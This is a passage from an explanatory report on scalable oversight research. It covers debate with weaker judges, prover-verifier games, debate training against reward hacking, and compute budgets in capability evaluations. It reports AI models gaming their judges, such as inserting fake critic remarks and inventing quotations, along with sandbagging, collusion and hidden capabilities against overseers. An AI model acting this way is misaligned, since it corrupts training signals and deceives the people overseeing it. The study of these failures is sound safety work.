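| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

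The three large gains are statistically clear, although the one for code fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In those three pairs, debate mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions, which is what an engineer looking for a hidden fault would want. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

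The difference in ability between debaters and judge doesn't explain which pairs benefited. On code, the first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap in solve rates, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only the Qwen pair gained. Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairs differed from the others in two ways. Their critics were better at recognising wrong solutions than their judges were when shown only the solution, and their judges worked through the problem themselves instead of just repeating the critic.

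For the second point, the researchers counted how often the judge had done its own checking when its verdict was correct. In debate, the three successful judges did so at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when there was also a critic. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two.

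Extra compute alone doesn't seem to explain the gain on code. Adding a second independent consultant doubled the compute used for consultancy but did not close the gap with debate. The researchers didn't repeat this check on the logic puzzles. Further rounds of argument rarely mattered, since a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's first response reached the same verdict as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

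This kind of debate is therefore unlikely to help much when the only trusted critic is a small model that is no better than the judge at finding faults. The study also tested how well judges catch honest mistakes rather than deliberately hidden faults, because the proposers were trying to solve the problems.

### People and AI models as judges

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported almost the opposite for AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the judges were people and weaker models. The debates covered 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technical developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. For example, one debater argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market. The other argued that the government had only supported research and had concluded that such flights weren't viable.

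The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read three short rounds of debate and chose again. Among these 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people instead questioned a single consultant, who was assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The final 57.6% isn't impressive by itself. If 92 people tossed coins, they would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The changes of mind are stronger evidence:

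| Format | People who started out wrong and changed their answer | People who started out right and changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were about three times as likely to change their answer as people who had been right. After consultancy, the two groups were almost equally likely to change their answer. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than debate did.

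The AI judges knew much more to begin with. This table gives their accuracy when the researchers simply asked them the question.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, refers to the change in accuracy. Every AI judge in the table except Gemma was still far more accurate after the debate than the people were.

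Because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, Carro and colleagues also told them to hold a belief about each topic, which was true in half the cases and false in the rest. This lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following instructions, since it was told to answer from that perspective, although it was also told to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough.

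AI judges did better in earlier work. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy for every kind of judge on claims about COVID-19. Models playing people with particular backgrounds were more accurate than the human judges, who were right 70.1% of the time.

A developer with spare compute could use a panel of judges, but Carro and colleagues found that seven AI judges were no more accurate than three. Letting seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts didn't help either. Copies in the minority often gave in, and did so more often when they were right. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the researchers had also given these judges different personal backgrounds, so the gain may not come from the mix of models. Adding copies of one judge raises the honest side's total compute, but the copies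 can all make the same mistake.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The May study compared judges' performance with and without a critic, while the October study compared it before and after a debate. The two comparisons can give different results for the same judge. Claude Sonnet 4 started at about 85% both times and ended at 78.9% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy. Debate looks harmless compared with consultancy, but the model would have done better on its own.

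The tasks also differed in what judges could check. A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can trace what the program does with that input. A judge can't confirm by reasoning alone that the United States banned supersonic flights, and has to know it already or decide which debater sounds more reliable. AI judges knew most of these facts, so they had less to learn from a debate than human judges did, and debaters could still talk them out of a right answer.

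Another difference is that the October debaters had to defend whichever statement they received, whereas the May critic could agree with a good solution. When the May critic objected, the judge therefore knew that a strong model had found something it thought was wrong.

Debate did not help very weak judges in any of the studies. It had no effect on Qwen3-4B and badly misled Gemma 3 4B, and Gemma 7B had done worse with debate in 2024. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Their human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they presumably faced the largest gap in ability and still benefited. But people differ from small models in many other ways, and may be better at keeping track of who has answered whom.

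A less combative format may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. With the weakest judge, the cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This is probably because a weak judge can follow an agreed line of reasoning more easily than a debate, while a strong judge learns something from the debate. The cooperative format is risky when a model might be lying, because if one model is stronger, it may talk the other into a false agreement, and the judge will never hear the objection.

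### Checking that makes the verdict worse

An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 found that giving a weak judge a few chances to check the facts can make its judgments worse. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries, using a page of description that the judge couldn't see. The judge could put some factual claims to another model, which had the page and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

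A judge as large as the debaters picked the dishonest side in 1.9% of 318 debates when no questions were allowed. Its error rate rose to 8.8% with one question and 9.4% with two, then fell to 5.3% with five. With twenty questions, it made no errors in a smaller set of 39 debates. The error rate of a judge with 8 billion parameters rose from 18.6% with no questions to 26.1% with two.

In some of the new errors, the judge asked about a roughly correct claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checking model answered "no". For example, one page recorded that somebody had paid a penalty but didn't mention whether there had been a dispute. The judge asked whether the text stated that the payment was made "without dispute", and the model answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed". In other errors, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the liar and trusted the liar more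 as a result. The larger judge mostly made the first kind of error, and the smaller judge mostly made the second.

The first problem is partly a fault in the fact-checker, and a better fact-checker might remove much of it. The second could be much harder to fix, because a dishonest debater can fill its argument with true statements that are easy to check. An engineer who has time to check only three claims about the rewrite may pick three of the true ones. In the theorems, by contrast, either the honest debater picks the point to check or it is chosen at random.

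People can also mislead themselves while checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4.

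The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by accepting all of them without any research. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have taken support for any one of its claims as support for its conclusion. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study.

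In a separate study, 192 people questioned a language model about similar problems, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues point out that most experiments avoid this bias by making the consultant wrong half the time, so the judge gains nothing by trusting it. Real overseers, however, usually deal with a system that has a good record. Even if the engineer's procedure hides which side the strong model favours, the engineer can probably guess, and may start out believing that side. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with a modern frontier model in which a protocol had helped human judges more than open consultancy did.

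### Scoring the reward for honesty

A judge's accuracy can be high even without oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge who believes whatever the model says. If the model happens to tell the truth 90% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time, but would believe the model just as readily if it lied.

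They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. A model argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer the probability *p*_true. In a separate run the model argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer the probability *p*_false. The *agent score difference* is

ASD = log *p*_true − log *p*_false.

If the judge gives the honest model a probability of 0.8 and the lying model 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is 0. A negative ASD means that the model does better by lying than by being honest. The two probabilities come from different runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. They do add up to 1 when two identical debaters speak simultaneously, because swapping which debater is honest leaves the transcript unchanged.

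The researchers also estimate how often a model that responds to this reward would tell the truth:

P(truth) = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)).

Here β describes how weakly the model responds to reward. With an ASD of 0.29, a model with β = 1 tells the truth about 57% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 about 95%. Training that makes a model better at pursuing reward would lower β, so even a small advantage for either honesty or lying could become decisive.

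In a trial with 100 school mathematics questions, GPT-4o mini was the judge, and some of the stronger models had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate had the highest agent score difference (ASD). Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone, apparently because the consultant could mislead the judge while answering its questions. More rounds of debate made no difference, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that in theory extra rounds help only on harder problems.

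The formula would also suit the case where the honest debater is weaker. Suppose the strong model debates the small trusted model, defending true claims in some debates and false ones in others, and the judge assigns its side a probability of 0.95 when it is honest and 0.85 when it is lying. The ASD is then only 0.11, because the judge favors the strong model almost as much when it lies. With equal debaters and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the ASD would be 1.39. Judge accuracy averaged over both cases would also be lower with the weaker honest debater, but the ASD directly measures how little the strong model would lose by lying.

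The benchmark relies on models instructed to lie. If a model is bad at lying, its *p*_false will be too low and the protocol will look better than it is.

### Hiding a text and limiting compute

Experimenters can't yet run debates with superhuman systems, so they weaken the judge instead. The honest debater's task depends on how they do this.

| What the judge lacks | What an honest debater can do about it |
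|---|---|
| The text | Quote the decisive passage |
| Knowledge of the subject | State the missing fact, if the judge will believe it |
| A calculator | Do the sum and show the steps |
| Skill at programming | Point to an input on which the program fails |
| Enough compute to follow the work | Find a short check that settles the dispute, if there is one |

The gap between judge and debater is easiest to close when the judge only lacks access to a text. One genuine quotation can settle the argument, even if the judge doesn't understand how the debater found it, and giving the judge the whole text would remove the gap entirely. But the engineer already has the full code of both programs, and that doesn't help. The fault may arise from how distant parts of the program interact, so there may be no single line to quote.

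Hidden-text experiments are still a good test of whether a liar can win by leaving things out, and whether an honest opponent will notice. They are much less informative about arguments the judge can read but not follow. Michael and colleagues acknowledged studying only a limited kind of expertise gap. Kenton and colleagues wanted the gap to come from differences in ability as well, and most of the benefit disappeared when they removed the hidden text.

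Using a smaller model as the judge comes closer to the real problem, but it changes several things at once. The smaller model knows less, reasons less well and may be easier to persuade. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* acknowledges that differences between models may not be enough to simulate the gap. Both 2026 studies measured how well the judge did alone, which shows how much room debate had to improve the verdict.

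An experimenter could isolate the effect of compute by using the same model for both debaters and the judge and limiting how long the judge may reason. The debaters might get 100,000 words of private reasoning, and the judge first 1,000 and then 10,000. The problems would have to be hard enough that the judge usually fails to solve them alone within its limit, because otherwise the debaters would have nothing to add.

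## Training a strong model against a weak judge

Providing the reward for training is harder than judging one finished answer, because training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. Suppose one trick always fools the judge, the model uses it once in 10,000 answers, and the judge rewards 70% of the model's other answers. In a single test, the judge will probably not see the trick. But if each round of training makes a kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its average reward, the odds of the model using the trick grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, per round. After 26 rounds, the model uses it in more than half of its answers.

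The judge uses the same amount of compute for each verdict throughout training, while the total compute used to search for its errors keeps growing. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the model learns a trick that earns more reward without better work. A critic who exposes the trick can reverse the process. If answers that use the trick then win only 50% of the time while other answers still win 70%, training makes the trick rarer.

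### Three training formats

Most earlier studies trained debaters to defend assigned answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* claimed the first gain in judge accuracy from such training, after previous attempts had failed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead let the model choose its own answer and measured whether its answers improved.

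They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The reward came from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. There were three formats:

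1. Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
2. Bob reads Alice's solution and criticises it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then decides.
3. Alice also replies to Bob before the judge decides.

The judge gives eight verdicts on each exchange. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. One model plays both roles, and it can reason privately before it writes. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

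In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. Bob's honesty therefore matters mainly because it affects what Alice learns.

### Reward rises while accuracy falls

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked early and then declined. To measure how closely the verdicts followed the truth, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

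MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Here *TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Her reward is 75%, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones is 0.63. If Alice later still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 69 of those and 28 of the wrong ones, her reward rises to 97% and the MCC falls to 0.14.

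The MCC fell steadily in the real runs without a critic. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's answer alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The two-point difference is small, and the paper's estimate that debate has a 99.87% chance of reaching the higher peak is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

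Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The researchers used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

The transcripts show that without a critic, Alice learned to write fake remarks by the judge or by Bob into her own solutions. She did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

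In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a pile during the day, in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, letter 8 has already been typed. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice assumed that letter 9 would come first after lunch, so she only counted which of the first seven letters might be left, and got 2⁷, or 128. But if *k* of those letters are left, letter 9 could come before, between or after them, or the secretary could have typed it already. That makes *k* + 2 possibilities, and adding them up over every possible pile gives 704. The judge accepted Alice's answer of 128, which came with an invented comment that Bob could find no flaws, although this format had no Bob.

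In a debate about a different problem, Alice's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. Bob pointed out that at the minimum she claimed, the equation has only one real root, and the judge correctly ruled against her. The flaw was simple enough for Bob to explain within his 100-word limit.

Tricks that fool the judge may also generalize more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, performance on new problems fell much more for the model trained on correct answers than for the one trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that the judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model could therefore learn a trick from a few problems and use it on many others.

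### A judge with less room to reason

The researchers then switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. This comes close to testing compute alone, because the judge was still the same model with the same knowledge.

The weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest when it saw only Alice's answer. A critic slowed this, and a critic followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice's validation accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with a critic and the full-strength judge. In preliminary runs with the full-strength judge, a rebuttal had shown no benefit.

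Even with the rebuttal, the weakened judge was less reliable than the full-strength one. Its MCC started lower and stayed lower, though it declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more for maintaining accuracy than the level of the MCC. Training can still work with many wrong verdicts as long as better answers get higher rewards on average, but someone who has to accept or reject one particular answer can't rely on that average.

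The arguments did not become honest either. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations.

### When the critic fools the judge

Bob has an advantage because he can fit his criticism to Alice's answer, while she has to write an answer that will survive any criticism. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. The word limit prevented this, but it could stop an honest Bob from explaining a subtle error.

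Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because attacking them brought him a higher reward. Early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which the critic also learned to mislead the judge, yet the answers still became more accurate.

In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train Bob while Alice stayed fixed. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones well when they rewarded him for that, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. An honest critic may therefore be able to tell that an answer is wrong and still fail to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its verdicts were too noisy for Bob to learn from.

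Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong but convincing answers. With the full-strength judge, training overrode the instruction and Alice's accuracy peaked at a similar level to before, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test because the deception came from an instruction rather than from a goal the model had learned.

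Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting debate training with models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Two years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had tried training the judge too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), a prover solves school mathematics problems and a smaller verifier scores its solutions. The researchers instruct the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince it.

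In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds, then train the prover against it. The new verifier can learn from tricks that fooled earlier verifiers, but only because the researchers know the correct answers.

In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results, but training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover of the same size can predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the problems at either extreme.

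The researchers also trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. After the first round, none found a way within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's compute. Some could still fool a verifier that had a thousandth until the fourth round. Giving the verifier more compute therefore made it harder to fool, at least with these attacks.

The researchers also wanted people to be able to check the solutions. Human reviewers had 45 seconds for each one. When the prover was trained only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder for reviewers to judge. Reviewers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds of training with the verifier.

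This clarity reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using separate models to solve problems and to explain the solutions, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One 7-billion-parameter model learns to solve problems, and a second model of the same size rewrites the solutions for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. Their version of the ordinary game, in which one model does both jobs, reached 22.3%, but the prover in that version couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the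 rewritten solutions easier to check.

### Learned questions and fixed checks

A verifier can do more if it can ask questions. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day trained verifiers to exchange several messages with a prover before deciding. They proved that a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they reach an approximate *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, expecting the prover to choose its best response.

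Training may not find such an equilibrium. The verifier has to do well on the worst possible input, but ordinary training improves its average performance. Its updates should also account for how the prover will respond, but calculating this exactly takes too much compute for large models.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini checked programs with help from GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. With the best formats for this help, accuracy was around 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone. But the verifier trained alone became much more accurate when the researchers fixed a training problem that had made it reject too many programs, so part of the original gain may be due to a weak baseline.

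Most formats also reduced the share of programs that the verifier judged wrongly in all ten attempts. This is a rough test of the worst case and does not guarantee reliability against every possible prover. Hammond and Adam-Day say their methods should not be understood as guaranteeing safety.

*Self-proving models* avoid the problem of training a sound verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says they must convince a fixed verifier written by hand. For example, a model might claim that 3,599 isn't prime and offer the factors 59 and 61. The verifier then checks that their product is 3,599. Training can make the model better at finding factors, but the verifier will still reject any whose product is wrong.

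The verifier must be sound against every prover, but the model's success rate at proving its answers is only an average over typical questions. The method only works when somebody knows how to write the verifier, so the engineer could use it for some properties of the rewritten program, but not for whether its error messages are clear.

### Equal provers in every experiment

In theory, the verifier in a prover-verifier game at equilibrium accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one. The table compares what training achieved in each experiment and how strong the honest and dishonest roles were.

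| Experiment | What training reached | Honest and dishonest roles |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Verifiers that were harder to fool, though attacks still beat some of them | One model with two sets of instructions |
| Kim and Lee | Rewritten solutions that kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time; fooling the verifier took more steps in the second round | One model with two sets of instructions; the sneaky role also saw the correct answer |
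| Hammond and Adam-Day | More accurate checking of programs, with no worst-case guarantee | GPT-4o as every prover |
| Guan and Hou | Little reliable learning in prover-estimator debate | Separate copies of the same starting model |
| Kenton and colleagues | Stable accuracy, but a critic that often bluffed | One model in both roles |

Kenton and colleagues also matched earlier versions of each debater against later ones. After about 40% of training, neither side consistently improved further, and they found no clear sign that the debaters were cycling through the same strategies. Unlike in Guan and Hou's failed runs, training seems to have settled into a fairly stable pattern, which included Bob's bluffing.

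None of these experiments deliberately gave the honest role less compute than the dishonest one. The word limit in the Gemini experiment restricted how much Bob could write but not how long he could reason privately.

The closest case is a set of preliminary runs in which Kenton and colleagues used a ready-made critic that stayed the same while the compute spent on training Alice kept growing. The results were similar to having no critic, or worse. They also cite an experiment that used best-of-N sampling instead of training, in which a critic helped but optimising the critic added little. Choosing among a limited number of samples may put less pressure on the critic than long training does. The engineer's small trusted model would face the harder version of this problem if it stayed fixed while the strong model trained against it.

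## What the compute gap implies for evaluation and deployment policy

Developers decide whether to release a model partly by measuring what it can do. If evaluators give it less compute than it will have in use, they may wrongly conclude that it can't do something. The engineer's small critic would then be checking a model more capable than the evaluation showed.

### How results change with the budget

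Evaluators usually limit how many *tokens* (words or parts of words) a language model may use on a task, partly to save money. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular, reports the results of raising this limit for hacking tasks. Raising it from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models made better use of high limits than older ones.

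AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds a little over 5 percentage points on average. A model that looked nearly harmless in the test could therefore cross a danger threshold if somebody paid for more tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the comparison to other kinds of work.

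| Task | Change in budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million tokens | Performance about 25% higher |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance about 22% higher |
| Hacking, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Completes tasks of 4 hours instead of 40 minutes |
| Hacking, strongest models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Completes tasks of 14 hours instead of 2 |
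| Simulated attack on a company network | At least 30 million | No model finished with less |
| Health questions | Beyond the usual budget | No gain |

The two hacking rows show how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. The longest task in AISI's hacking suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in hacking ability is about 60% steeper when AISI measures it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and new models differ most from old ones on those tasks.

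Extra compute seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. It may help less where feedback is slow or unreliable, and AISI notes that results from METR, an independent evaluator, suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks. This affects what an adversary can do with extra compute. A model hiding a fault in a program can keep revising the program until it passes every test, but it can't test whether an argument will persuade the judge unless it can practise on a copy of the judge.

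### Matching the budget in use

AISI recommends testing at several compute budgets and reporting the score at each. A score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Evaluators would then not have to match each customer's budget, as long as they tested up to the point where more tokens made no difference.

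This is affordable for now. An attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000. But on MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens. At the same price per token, an attempt of that size would cost $200, and all 1,000 attempts would cost $200,000. MirrorCode resembles the engineer's rewrite, so the larger figure is more relevant here.

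The cost is also likely to grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the length of software task that models complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. According to AISI, a task ten times as long takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens. If both trends hold, evaluators will need five to ten times as many tokens per attempt each year, though falling prices may offset part of the added cost. AISI has released optstop, a tool that saves compute by ending tests once their estimates are precise or stable enough, but a stable score at a small budget doesn't show how much a larger budget would raise it.

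Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls at first, then rises once most of the extra tokens go into hopeless attempts. The budget at which it is lowest is sensible for estimating what a criminal with limited money could do, but less suitable for an adversary that already has the compute and may accept a very poor return for one success.

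Even evaluators who match the compute used for each task can't match the total used in deployment. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 runs. Evaluators who watch 1,000 runs have about a 1% chance of seeing it, but it will happen about 100 times in 10 million runs for customers. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, evaluators need about 300 runs with no harmful cases. For a rate below one in 100,000, they need about 300,000. These figures hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment.

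A larger token budget corrects the mistake of stopping an evaluation too early, but a deceptive model can still fail on purpose, even with 50 million tokens.

A test of an oversight method should give the adversary the compute it will have in use, and give the honest debater and judge only what they will have. If both debaters receive 50 million tokens in the test, but the honest one will have only 1 million in practice, the test measures an equal contest that won't occur in use. The overseers' compute budget doesn't have to match the adversary's. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, the test only has to show that the honest side has enough compute to follow the transcript.

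Realistic test conditions can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then restricted internet access and added monitoring during the tests. Evaluators who give an agent a larger compute budget therefore have more to monitor, and the precautions make the test less like real use.

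### What outside evaluators get

METR reviewed Anthropic's models or risk assessments several times in 2026, each time with different access.

| Date | Subject | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Access to the model, 38 difficult software tasks, a little information from Anthropic | The tasks were too easy to show the model's upper limit |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days of access with visible reasoning, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Few tests by METR itself; Anthropic could edit the summary |
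| October | Anthropic's case that risk from misalignment was low | Anthropic's internal risk report | No other evidence; Anthropic could veto publication |
| November | How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Extensive private data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In June, METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities by testing alone. In September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and earlier trends. An evaluator with ten days can run only a limited number of long attempts and has to trust much of the developer's evidence.

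Giving an evaluator better access doesn't let everyone else check its results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't see most of the evidence behind them.

The October review is the most relevant to oversight. The company's *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) had argued that, as of July 2026, misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Its first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to act against their overseers without being noticed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that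 the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A judgement based on a model's limited capabilities has to change as those capabilities grow. The risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

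In an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer doesn't have this evidence when first deciding whether to release a model, and such evidence reveals little about a model that is waiting for a rare opportunity.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra also argues that a model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them.

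### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* is a developer's argument, set out step by step with the evidence for each step, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues work out what such an argument would have to prove for a model trained by debate. Their example is a slightly superhuman AI researcher that a company uses internally.

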